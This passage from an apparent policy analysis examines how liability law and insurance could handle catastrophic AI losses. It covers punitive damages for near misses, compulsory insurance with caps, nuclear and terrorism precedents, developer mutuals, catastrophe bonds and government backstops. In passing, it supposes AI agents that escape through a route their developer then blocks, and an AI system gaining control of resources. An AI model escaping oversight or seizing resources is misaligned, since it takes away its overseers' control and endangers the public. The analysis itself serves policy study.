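| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive programme is best for society, but the basic one is cheapest for the developer. Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule would give the developer a significant incentive to choose one of the better programmes, because the developer could avoid liability by taking reasonable care.

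This is only partly true of his example. If courts required the advanced programme, the developer would comply, because it would pay $50 million instead of the basic programme's $60 million. If courts required the comprehensive programme, which costs $200 million, the developer would save money by choosing the basic one and risking bankruptcy.

The developer's wealth matters more here than the choice between strict liability and negligence. Under strict liability, the comprehensive programme becomes the cheapest option for a developer with more than $37.5 billion. The threshold is $30 billion under a negligence rule that requires the programme. Anthropic's reported $131 billion is well above both figures.

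Even a rich developer would ignore part of the harm if it were large enough. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a company worth less than $1 trillion chooses between two ways of releasing a model. Each has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, which would cost $1 trillion with one release and $5 trillion with the other. Strict liability would bankrupt the company in either case, so it has no reason to choose the safer release if the other is more profitable. After a disaster, a company that expects to go bankrupt may also take bigger gambles, since large profits could save it and another disaster would cost it little more.

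### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's proposal is meant to solve the insolvency problem. A developer cannot pay for a $1 trillion disaster, but it may be able to pay for a smaller accident that exposes the same danger. The court would therefore add the expected cost of the disaster to the compensation for the accident. In simplified form:

Punitive award = (probability of the disaster × harm from the disaster) ÷ probability of the smaller accident

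If the disaster has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, its expected harm is $100 million. If a smaller accident has a 1% chance of happening, the award for it is $10 billion. The developer's expected payment is then $100 million, equal to the expected harm from the disaster.

| Probability of a $1 trillion disaster | Award if the smaller accident had a 1% chance | Award if it had a 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|
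| 1 in 10,000 | $10 billion | $100 billion |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $100 million | $1 billion |

The awards differ by a factor of 1,000, and the court could not tell from the accident alone which row or column was right. The higher awards also bring back the insolvency problem. A developer with $5 billion could not pay a $10 billion award, so the rule would provide only half the intended deterrence.

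*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) makes four objections to this use of punitive damages. It has no precedent in the courts and might violate the constitutional guarantee of due process. Smaller accidents that reliably indicate a larger danger could be hard to find. Courts would estimate the link between the accidents and the danger inconsistently and without all the available information. Developers would therefore get such a confused signal that they might spend money on lawyers instead of safety.

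Supreme Court decisions support the constitutional objection. In 2003 the Court said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If the accident caused $10 million of damage, that would limit the award to less than $100 million, below every figure in the table. The Court has also considered harm that the plaintiff could have suffered when judging the size of an award, but in 2007 it ruled that juries may not use punitive damages to punish harm to people outside the lawsuit, which would include most victims of a $1 trillion disaster. California and several other states prohibit insurance against punitive damages for the policyholder's own misconduct, so an insurer might not be allowed to pay.

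Developers could also prevent the smaller accidents without reducing the larger danger. For example, a company could block the one route its agents had used to escape, but leave their tendency to escape unchanged. There would then be fewer lawsuits and fewer near misses for insurers to learn from.

Weil accepts that this could happen. In a discussion of his post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he says the formula should depend heavily on how closely the two risks are linked. In other comments, he says punitive damages would apply only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the larger one. This would make it less profitable to suppress warning signs, but the court would have to estimate the link as well as the two probabilities. He also admits that the scheme can deter only disasters associated with smaller, more likely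 accidents, and that he does not know of a politically realistic policy for the others.

Trout's alternative is a government programme that charges developers a fee for each large training run and uses a survey of experts to set it. For the same $1 trillion disaster, the fee would be $100 million if the probability were 1 in 10,000 and $1 million if it were 1 in 1,000,000. The disaster's missing probability still matters as much as before, but setting the fee does not require the probability of a smaller accident. Developers also pay before any harm occurs, so the fee does not depend on finding a suitable near miss.

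### A cap and compulsory insurance

For catastrophes that insurers can at least partly cover, Trout would make developers strictly liable up to a cap and require them to buy insurance, following the precedent of nuclear power. Their liability would also be exclusive, meaning victims could claim only from the developer, not from its customers or suppliers.

Trout argues that the companies most likely to succeed may be those that most underestimate the risk, because caution slows development. An insurance premium would make them pay for the risk in advance, whatever they believed about it. Exclusive liability would also help insurers, since they would not have to reserve money for claims against many companies over the same event.

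A legislature could choose the cap without a loss model. Trout would set it well above what developers could pay themselves, so it would reduce what they actually pay by less than it reduces what they legally owe. He suggests that a cap much higher than $200 billion would probably make developers scale back their activity without making them more careful. He offers no data for that figure, and the right cap depends on which further precautions developers could buy. In the table of safety programmes, for instance, a developer with $40 billion to lose would already choose the most expensive programme under strict liability.

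The minimum amount of insurance is harder to set. At today's top limit of $50 million, a developer would need 4,000 policies to reach $200 billion. A law requiring that much would force developers to stop work. A legislature could instead start with an amount that insurers were willing to sell, such as $1 billion, and leave the developer to cover losses between that and the cap from its own assets. But without a loss model, the legislature could not know whether $1 billion would cover most disasters or very few. Victims would also receive nothing for losses beyond what the insurer and the developer could pay.

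Weil would instead require more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College (2026), where he presented his framework in February. Regulators could apply such a rule using capability tests, but they would still have to decide how much cover each capability requires.

Trout also expects compulsory insurance to make developers safer. He thinks insurers would have to pool their money and so would not compete with one another, which would lead them to model how disasters could happen, inspect developers and fund safety research. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) compares more industries and recommends a narrower requirement, covering only catastrophic risks at a few major developers. It would encourage them to form a specialized insurer, ideally one they own jointly, and prohibit each from relying on an insurer it alone owns. He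 doubts that such an insurer would form without a law.

The prohibition is important because if a developer with $5 billion insured itself through its own subsidiary, victims would have no more money to claim against than they would without the insurance.

### Developers, deployers and attackers

The main argument for making only developers liable is that they know their models best and can prevent harm most cheaply. Trout cites research suggesting that businesses using AI have less influence over the outcome as models become more autonomous. Making only developers liable would also be simpler for victims, who would not have to work out which of several companies to sue.

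Businesses that deploy AI can still do a lot to reduce the risk. Suppose a power company could spend $1 million on limiting its AI agent's permissions to avoid a 1% chance of a $1 billion blackout. This would prevent $10 million in expected losses, but the company would have much less reason to do it if victims could claim only from the model's developer. The developer could require such limits in its contracts, but it would struggle to check that thousands of customers had complied. The law could let the developer recover money from careless customers, but customers would then need liability insurance again.

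Ramakrishnan gives the example of a university that carelessly adapts a copy of a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases. He thinks the university may be liable if a patient is misdiagnosed, but the developer should not be unless it had reason to expect the university to be careless. A general-purpose model has so many possible uses that its developer cannot foresee or easily insure against all of them. For similar reasons, courts have protected makers of sound components from liability when another company built a defective product around those components. Ramakrishnan is arguing against strict liability in general, and his argument has less force against Trout's proposal, which would cover only catastrophes and near-catastrophes.

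Victims usually can't collect damages from attackers, who have disappeared or have no money. A developer can still be negligent for making their crime possible. In 2008, for example, Florida's supreme court ruled that an organization holding anthrax had a duty to guard against theft and misuse.

Suppose attackers use a stolen model to cause $1 billion in losses to a hospital group's patients, and a jury assigns 70% of the blame to the attackers, 20% to the hospital group for poor security and 10% to the developer. Under joint and several liability, the patients could collect their full losses from the developer, which would then have to seek repayment from the others. Under several liability, the developer would owe only its 10%, and the attackers' 70% would probably go unpaid. Some American states use one rule, some use the other, and some mix them. The developer's insurer could therefore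 owe $1 billion in one state and $100 million in another for the same attack, even if it had predicted the attack perfectly.

### US and EU law in late 2026

According to Ramakrishnan, ordinary negligence is the only kind of US tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers. Courts have not decided whether an AI model is a product. If it is, plaintiffs could also sue under the stricter rules for defective products. In 2025, a federal trial court in Florida treated a chatbot as a product in a case over a teenager's death, but the companies agreed in January 2026 to settle that case and four others. Ball observes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that most tort cases are dismissed or settled and so produce no precedent. Insurers therefore have few rulings to help them predict how courts will decide future cases.

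Product liability would also miss some of the most important events, because it applies only when a company sells or distributes a product. OpenAI, for example, had not released the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. Negligence can cover models that a developer uses internally, but it covers purely financial losses only in narrow circumstances. Most of the 5,000 firms in the earlier outage example would therefore have to rely on their contracts, which may limit their claims to a year's fees.

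Legislatures have so far concentrated on smaller harms. California allows people to sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots, and it bars defendants from arguing that they are not liable because an AI system acted autonomously. The AI LEAD Act, a bill in Congress, would create a federal right to sue AI developers based on product liability.

In 2025 the legal scholar Kevin Frazier supported a ten-year federal ban on state AI regulation and argued that it was too early to rely on existing tort law because norms for AI were still forming. Weil opposed the ban in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025). Frazier has a point about negligence, since juries look to common practice and there is little of it for frontier AI. But removing liability would leave victims to bear the losses while the norms developed.

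Lawyers who support liability also disagree about how much it can achieve. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) responded to Ramakrishnan and two co-authors, who thought tort law should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrived. Later that year, Ramakrishnan called tort law the best way to regulate AI for the time being, since highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. By 2026 he thought such capabilities were appearing, and he now considers regulation before release urgent.

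The European Union has gone further in treating software as a product. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, includes AI systems and applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. The manufacturer of a defective product is liable without proof of carelessness, and the directive sets no cap on liability. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If technical complexity makes full proof excessively difficult, courts must also presume a defect or causal link that the victim has shown to be likely. An attacker's contribution to the harm does not reduce what the manufacturer owes.

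Under EU product liability law, a manufacturer can usually avoid liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence could protect developers against claims for the least foreseeable AI failures. The European Commission also proposed a separate AI liability directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault and causation under national law, but it announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

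The product directive compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury, and damage to property or data that they do not use purely for work. It could help victims of an epidemic if they could link the epidemic to a defective model. It would not have covered Hugging Face's stolen code or the lost revenue of firms in a $3 billion outage.

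## Sharing losses through pools, bonds and government guarantees

Pools, bonds and government guarantees could cover losses beyond what a developer and its insurers can pay. Congress set up such schemes for nuclear accidents and terrorism before anyone had a credible model of either risk. A government can evidently decide who pays for a catastrophe without knowing how likely it is, but then it can't estimate how much its guarantee is worth.

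### The Price-Anderson Act

In the 1950s, American utilities mostly refused to build nuclear power plants without affordable insurance, and insurers would cover only $60 million per accident. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government money and limited total liability for one accident to the combined $560 million.

James Ramey, the congressional staff director who proposed the $500 million, later described it as a "common sense" compromise between companies that wanted an unlimited guarantee and members of Congress who wanted none. It was not based on any calculation. Earlier in 1957, a study for the Atomic Energy Commission, WASH-740, had estimated that a worst-case accident could cause $7 billion in property damage, more than twelve times the new limit. The study gave no firm probability for such an accident.

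The government's share shrank as the industry grew.

| Year | Private insurers | Reactor owners jointly | Government | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | $60 million | None | $500 million | $560 million |
| About 1975 | $125 million | None | $435 million | $560 million |
| 1978 | $140 million | $315 million | $105 million | $560 million |
| 2025 | $500 million | $15.8 billion | No fixed amount | $16.3 billion |

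The reactor owners pay their layer only after an accident, wherever it happens. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), each would now owe up to $165.9 million per reactor, including a 5% surcharge, and the scheme covers 95 reactors. But owners have to pay at most $24.7 million per reactor a year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years.

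If losses exceeded $16.3 billion, Congress would have to decide whether to pay more, and the act does not say where the money would come from. CSIS describes the federal government as backing the private layers, but the government has promised no fixed sum for today's large reactors.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* explains that all other US property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, which leaves little room for silent cover. It also reports that after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurance adjusters advanced living expenses to evacuated families, and insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, roughly half of the $140 million available.

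No accident has been expensive enough to reach the owners' layer. In January 2002, soon after Enron collapsed, testimony to the U.S. Senate questioned whether restructured power companies could be relied on to pay if one did. A similar AI scheme would have far fewer payers. A $15 billion bill would come to $158 million for each of 95 reactors, but $3 billion for each of five AI developers. Those developers would owe the money just when the catastrophe had probably reduced the value of all five.

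### The nuclear insurers' record

Trout uses nuclear insurance as evidence that insurers can price a rare disaster with very little data. A 1981 study inferred from nuclear insurers' premiums that they expected serious core damage about once in 400 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year). The Rasmussen Report, a 1975 government study, had estimated once in 20,000 reactor-years. A 1992 retrospective study of actual accidents found that the insurers' estimate had been closer.

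The comparison is impressive, but the premiums may already have reflected Three Mile Island, since the 1981 study came out two years after that accident. Trout and colleagues date the accurate pricing to the 1970s.

A premium also tends to overstate how often an insurer expects a full loss, because it includes expenses, profit and smaller claims. In 2025 a site with one reactor paid about $1.1 million on average for $500 million of cover. Even if insurers spent all of that on full losses, they could pay for only one about every 455 years, so they presumably expect full losses less often than that.

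At a rate of once in 400 reactor-years, a fleet of 95 reactors would have one core-damage accident about every four years, but no US power reactor has had one since 1979. Safer operation probably explains much of the difference, so an estimate that is roughly right in one decade can be far too high in a later one. AI systems change much faster than reactors, so estimates of their risk may become outdated sooner.

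Core damage doesn't always lead to a catastrophe. Part of the core melted at Three Mile Island, but the claims were modest. *Accidents and Bookies*, a law journal article about a challenge to the act, cites the Rasmussen Report's estimate that the chance of a catastrophic accident was about one in a million per reactor per year. The trial court in that case found that the report underestimated the danger and that there was a real probability of losses above the $560 million limit, according to the Environmental Law Reporter. The Supreme Court reversed the ruling in 1978 and left the limit in place.

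Insurers did not need to settle that dispute, because their own payments were capped at $140 million. Trout acknowledges that insurers have not substantially increased their maximum cover since 1957, after adjusting for inflation. Their record is therefore good evidence that private insurers can price a limited first layer, but little evidence about whether they can price the layers above it.

### How large is the nuclear subsidy?

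Critics call the liability limit a subsidy, because reactor owners don't pay for losses above it. Supporters reply that victims get an assured source of money, which ordinary lawsuits might provide more slowly or not at all. The Congressional Research Service compares the limit with damages to the public from the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which have exceeded $90 billion.

If an accident at one American reactor caused a $90 billion loss, about $74 billion of it would be above the limit. (An accident involving three reactors, as at Fukushima, would have a higher limit of $47.8 billion.) The value of the subsidy depends on how likely the accident is.

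| Yearly chance of a $90 billion accident, per reactor | Expected loss above the limit, per reactor | For all 95 reactors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $74,000 a year | $7 million a year |
| 1 in 20,000 | $3.7 million a year | $350 million a year |

Congress could set the limit without choosing between these rows, but nobody can calculate its cost to the public without choosing one. A cap on AI developers' liability would raise the same problem.

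Trout also criticizes how the government set the fees for its guarantee. It multiplied a plant's maximum power output by a fixed number, so making a plant safer did not lower its owner's fee.

### Terrorism cover after September 11

Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, out of total damage of about $80 billion. Insurers and reinsurers responded by excluding terrorism or raising prices steeply. At Chicago's O'Hare airport, the premium for each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold.

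Trout concludes that insurers are fairly good at pricing risks they recognize but fail badly with risks they have not considered. For example, life insurers had modelled pandemics and coped with Covid-19, while many business interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns and took heavy losses.

The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 restored cover by limiting what insurers could lose. The government contributes once the Treasury has certified an attack and insured losses for the year exceed $200 million. Under the terms Congress renewed in 2019, each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums for the types of insurance the act covers. The government then pays 80% of the insurer's losses above the deductible, and the insurer pays the other 20%, until total losses reach $100 billion in a year.

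For example, suppose an insurer with $1 billion of relevant premiums owes its customers $700 million after an attack. It pays the first $200 million. Of the remaining $500 million, the government pays $400 million and the insurer $100 million.

Insurers pay nothing in advance for this guarantee. If their own share of the losses falls below an amount set by a formula, the Treasury must recover some or all of its payments, plus 40%, through surcharges on commercial policyholders. It may choose to recover more.

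None of these terms requires an estimate of the probability of an attack, which helps explain how Congress could start the scheme 14 months after the attacks. The terms also do little to reward care. Owners of rural warehouses pay the surcharge as well as owners of skyscrapers, and an insurer pays no more for federal protection if it insures a riskier building. CSIS notes that Trout and colleagues regard the scheme as a subsidy in practice and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. Congress has reduced the subsidy over time. At the start, the deductible was 7% of premiums and the government paid 90% of the losses above it.

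The act also requires insurers to offer terrorism cover. An AI scheme without a similar requirement might have few losses to share, since insurers could continue to exclude AI.

### Four proposals for AI

The table sets out the main proposals for catastrophic AI losses.

| Proposal | Who bears the loss | Trigger | What the price depends on | How it could weaken care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual owned by developers | Member developers, up to a limit | A member's liability for a listed kind of catastrophe | Members' risks relative to one another, and the size of the fund | Members pay for one another's mistakes |
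| Catastrophe bond | Investors, up to the amount they invested | A court award, a measured event or total industry losses | Expected loss, plus the extra return investors demand | Investors' money spares the developer part of the loss |
| Trout's state insurer | The government, which collects fees in advance | Left open | An expert survey of the probability of disaster | The fee may not fall when a developer takes more care |
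| CSIS's staged backstop | Developers and insurers, then the industry, then the government | Official certification of a defined AI event above a set loss | Nothing for the loss shares, but a probability for any risk-based fee | Developers may count on federal money |

#### A developers' mutual

Insurers told Trout that a few of them might sell a developer up to a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, at a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the limit. He expects the market to fail much above $500 million. His version of compulsory insurance would require about $2 billion or more, so developers would need another source of cover. He would encourage them to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, with the threat that regulators would otherwise make ordinary insurers cover them jointly at a higher price.

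The nuclear industry has such a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. Its members must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry set up after Three Mile Island to inspect plants and spread good practice. Trout reports that when a utility once failed to act on the institute's warnings, the institute shared them with the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

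The nuclear industry's mutual insurer covers owners' own property, while a separate pool of ordinary insurers covers harm to the public. Owners have a direct interest in strict inspections because a meltdown would wreck their own plants. An AI developer might suffer little direct damage from an epidemic its model helped to start, so its interest in strict inspections would depend more on whether victims could win in court.

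A mutual insurer could start with a very rough estimate of the risk, because members can pay extra after a bad year and receive surpluses back after good ones. It can divide the cost by estimating each member's share of the risk, without knowing how likely a catastrophe is. If five developers wanted to collect $100 million a year and judged that one created 40% of the danger, that one would pay $40 million. They would still need the probability of a catastrophe to know whether $100 million a year was enough.

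A mutual with five members cannot spread risk as widely as one with thousands of homeowners, and a flaw in a shared training method could affect several members at once. Sharing losses also makes each developer less responsible for the harm it causes. If all five contributed equally, a developer that caused a $1 billion claim would pay only $200 million of it through the mutual. Inspections and higher premiums for careless members could offset this, if the mutual was willing to impose them on the members that own it. Trout would require the mutual to hold a high financial-strength rating, which would make it harder for members to keep premiums too low.

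#### Catastrophe bonds

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that developers raise cover from investors instead. Investors would put money into a separate company, which would hold it in safe assets. The developer would pay investors a yearly return, called a coupon. Investors would get their money back if no catastrophe occurred, but some or all of it would go towards the losses if the trigger were met. Because the money would be set aside in advance, payment would not depend on anyone's solvency after the disaster.

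The proposal assumes an expected loss of 2% of the investment each year. Investors would want that 2% plus four to six times that amount for taking a novel risk, which gives a coupon of 10% to 14%. If five developers each spent $10 million a year, the bonds would provide $350 million to $500 million of cover. According to AI Frontiers, the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

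A trigger based on court awards would be accurate but slow. One based on a measured event, such as an AI system gaining control of a certain amount of resources, would be faster but might pay out when nobody had been hurt. A trigger based on total AI losses across the industry would avoid disputes about which developer was to blame, but a careful developer could then share the cost of a careless one's failure.

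AI Frontiers also argues that if nobody bought the bonds at plausible prices, that would suggest the risk is higher than developers and regulators had assumed. One objection is that investors need a model to price the bonds. Sellers of hurricane bonds normally give buyers a modelling firm's estimate of the expected loss, but the 2% figure for AI is an assumption that no claims record supports.

A coupon alone does not disclose what investors think the probability is. The table shows four ways to arrive at a coupon of 12%.

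| Extra return, as a multiple of expected loss | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4% |
| 5 | 2% |
| 11 | 1% |
| 23 | 0.5% |

AI Frontiers reports multiples of roughly 2 to 5 for past catastrophe bonds, and higher ones for poorly modelled risks. An investor who knew almost nothing about AI might demand a multiple of 23 and still believe a catastrophe was unlikely. A failed sale would be even harder to interpret. AI Frontiers notes that a catastrophe would probably cause AI shares to fall, so investors who already owned many of them might refuse the bonds at almost any price.

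Comparing bond prices could be more useful. If two developers issued bonds with identical terms and one had to pay 14% interest while the other paid 10%, investors would apparently consider the first developer riskier. A sudden change in one bond's price after an incident would also be informative. Investors may demand extra interest from every developer because the risk is poorly understood, but that extra largely cancels out in such comparisons. A mutual could use them to divide costs among its members.

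But the proposal would link part of each coupon to an index of developers' safety practices. The more the index determined the coupon, the less differences between coupons would reflect investors' own views. Investors would also need good public information, so AI Frontiers proposes that developers publish risk measurements and accept outside audits.

#### The state as insurer

Trout's state insurer of last resort would cover risks too large for private insurers, in return for the training-run fees described earlier. The fees would depend on the computing power used as well as on the expert survey.

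The survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, which pays people for answers that are more common than respondents predicted. Suppose 30% of experts say that the yearly chance of a certain disaster is above 1 in 1,000, but the experts had predicted on average that only 15% would say so. Those who gave that answer would earn a bonus. People who hold a view tend to expect it to be more common than others do, so an honest answer has the best chance of being more common than predicted, as long as most other respondents also answer honestly.

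Developers would take part because they have private knowledge of their models, but they would also want to report low risks. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answers when calculating its own fee and ensuring that most respondents are independent. Even so, the method rewards honesty, and there is no record of catastrophes to check honest answers against, so the government would pay the experts for their answers even if they all made the same mistake.

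Trout would use some of the fees to match developers' contributions to safety research, with a larger match for projects that several developers support. Under the formula he recommends, a project that received $1 million from each of four developers would end up with $16 million, while one that received $4 million from a single developer would get no extra money. The research could reduce the danger even if the fees were inaccurate. For the very worst risks, the fees would be the useful part of the programme, since Trout acknowledges that a government could not pay for an existential catastrophe either.

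CSIS prefers layers of cover modelled on Price-Anderson. It cites a sketch by Trout and colleagues that starts with about $500 million of private cover, followed by an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars and then federal money. Congress would define in advance the kind of model failure covered, the minimum loss and the official who certifies the event. CSIS cites the dispute between the drug company Merck and its insurers over the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack as a warning about vague triggers. They disagreed over whether a war exclusion applied to roughly $1.4 billion of claims, and did not settle until January 2024.

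CSIS wants Congress to prepare the backstop now but calibrate it with data from a national AI incident database. That database would help most with the losses that private insurers cover. If Congress waited for a reliable estimate of how often losses exceed $10 billion, it might not act until after the first catastrophe, as happened with terrorism.

The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think fears about AI's insurability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because a market will develop as it did for cyber risks. CSIS replies that in that case the backstop would never pay out and would cost nothing. But a developer that expects the government to cover the worst losses may buy less insurance or take more risks, even if the government never pays. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) raises a related objection, that state-backed compensation could let companies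 keep the profits while the public bears the losses. It finds more support for full state funding where the government itself develops or deploys the AI.

In March 2026, four Chinese government bodies issued guidelines that make AI a priority for specialized insurance and call for a national risk-reserve system, with pilots in three regions around Beijing, Shanghai and the Pearl River Delta. CSIS says the purpose is to speed up technology adoption. The AI policies it reports from China's largest property insurer cover infringement and reputational claims, which are not catastrophic losses. In the United States, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft federal AI law in June 2026. CSIS discusses the draft's provisions on auditors and incident reports, and recommends the federal backstop separately.

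### A $20 billion loss

Suppose a frontier developer's model causes a $20 billion loss for which the developer is legally liable. The developer pays the first $500 million, private insurers pay the next $500 million, and a mutual covers the losses between $1 billion and $10 billion. The government pays the rest. Five developers, including the one at fault, own the mutual and contribute equally.

A layer begins to pay when losses reach its attachment point. The table shows the effect of raising the government's attachment point from $10 billion to $15 billion, with the mutual covering the extra $5 billion.

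| Who pays | Government pays above $10 billion | Government pays above $15 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Developer at fault | $2.3 billion | $3.3 billion |
| Other four developers | $7.2 billion | $11.2 billion |
| Private insurers | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Government | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| Total | $20 billion | $20 billion |

Taxpayers gain $5 billion and the insurers are unaffected. The developer at fault pays only a fifth of the increase, while its competitors pay the rest. The change would affect no one if the loss were $8 billion.

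The higher attachment point gives the five developers more reason to prevent losses from growing beyond $10 billion. Between $10 billion and $15 billion, the developer at fault would pay 20 cents of each extra dollar instead of nothing, and the other four would have a stronger incentive to inspect it. The developers would also need to be able to pay. If the one at fault went bankrupt after the disaster, the mutual could be up to $2.8 billion short unless the other four agreed to cover its share.

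The change's expected annual value depends on the missing probability. If the chance of the $20 billion loss were 1 in 1,000, moving the attachment point would transfer an expected $5 million a year from taxpayers to developers. At 1 in 50, it would transfer $100 million.

The government could also keep the lower attachment point and recover its $10 billion afterwards, as the terrorism scheme partly does. If the five developers split the repayment equally over ten years, each would pay $200 million a year before interest. Taxpayers would then be lending the money instead of giving it away, but the developer at fault might no longer exist to repay its share.
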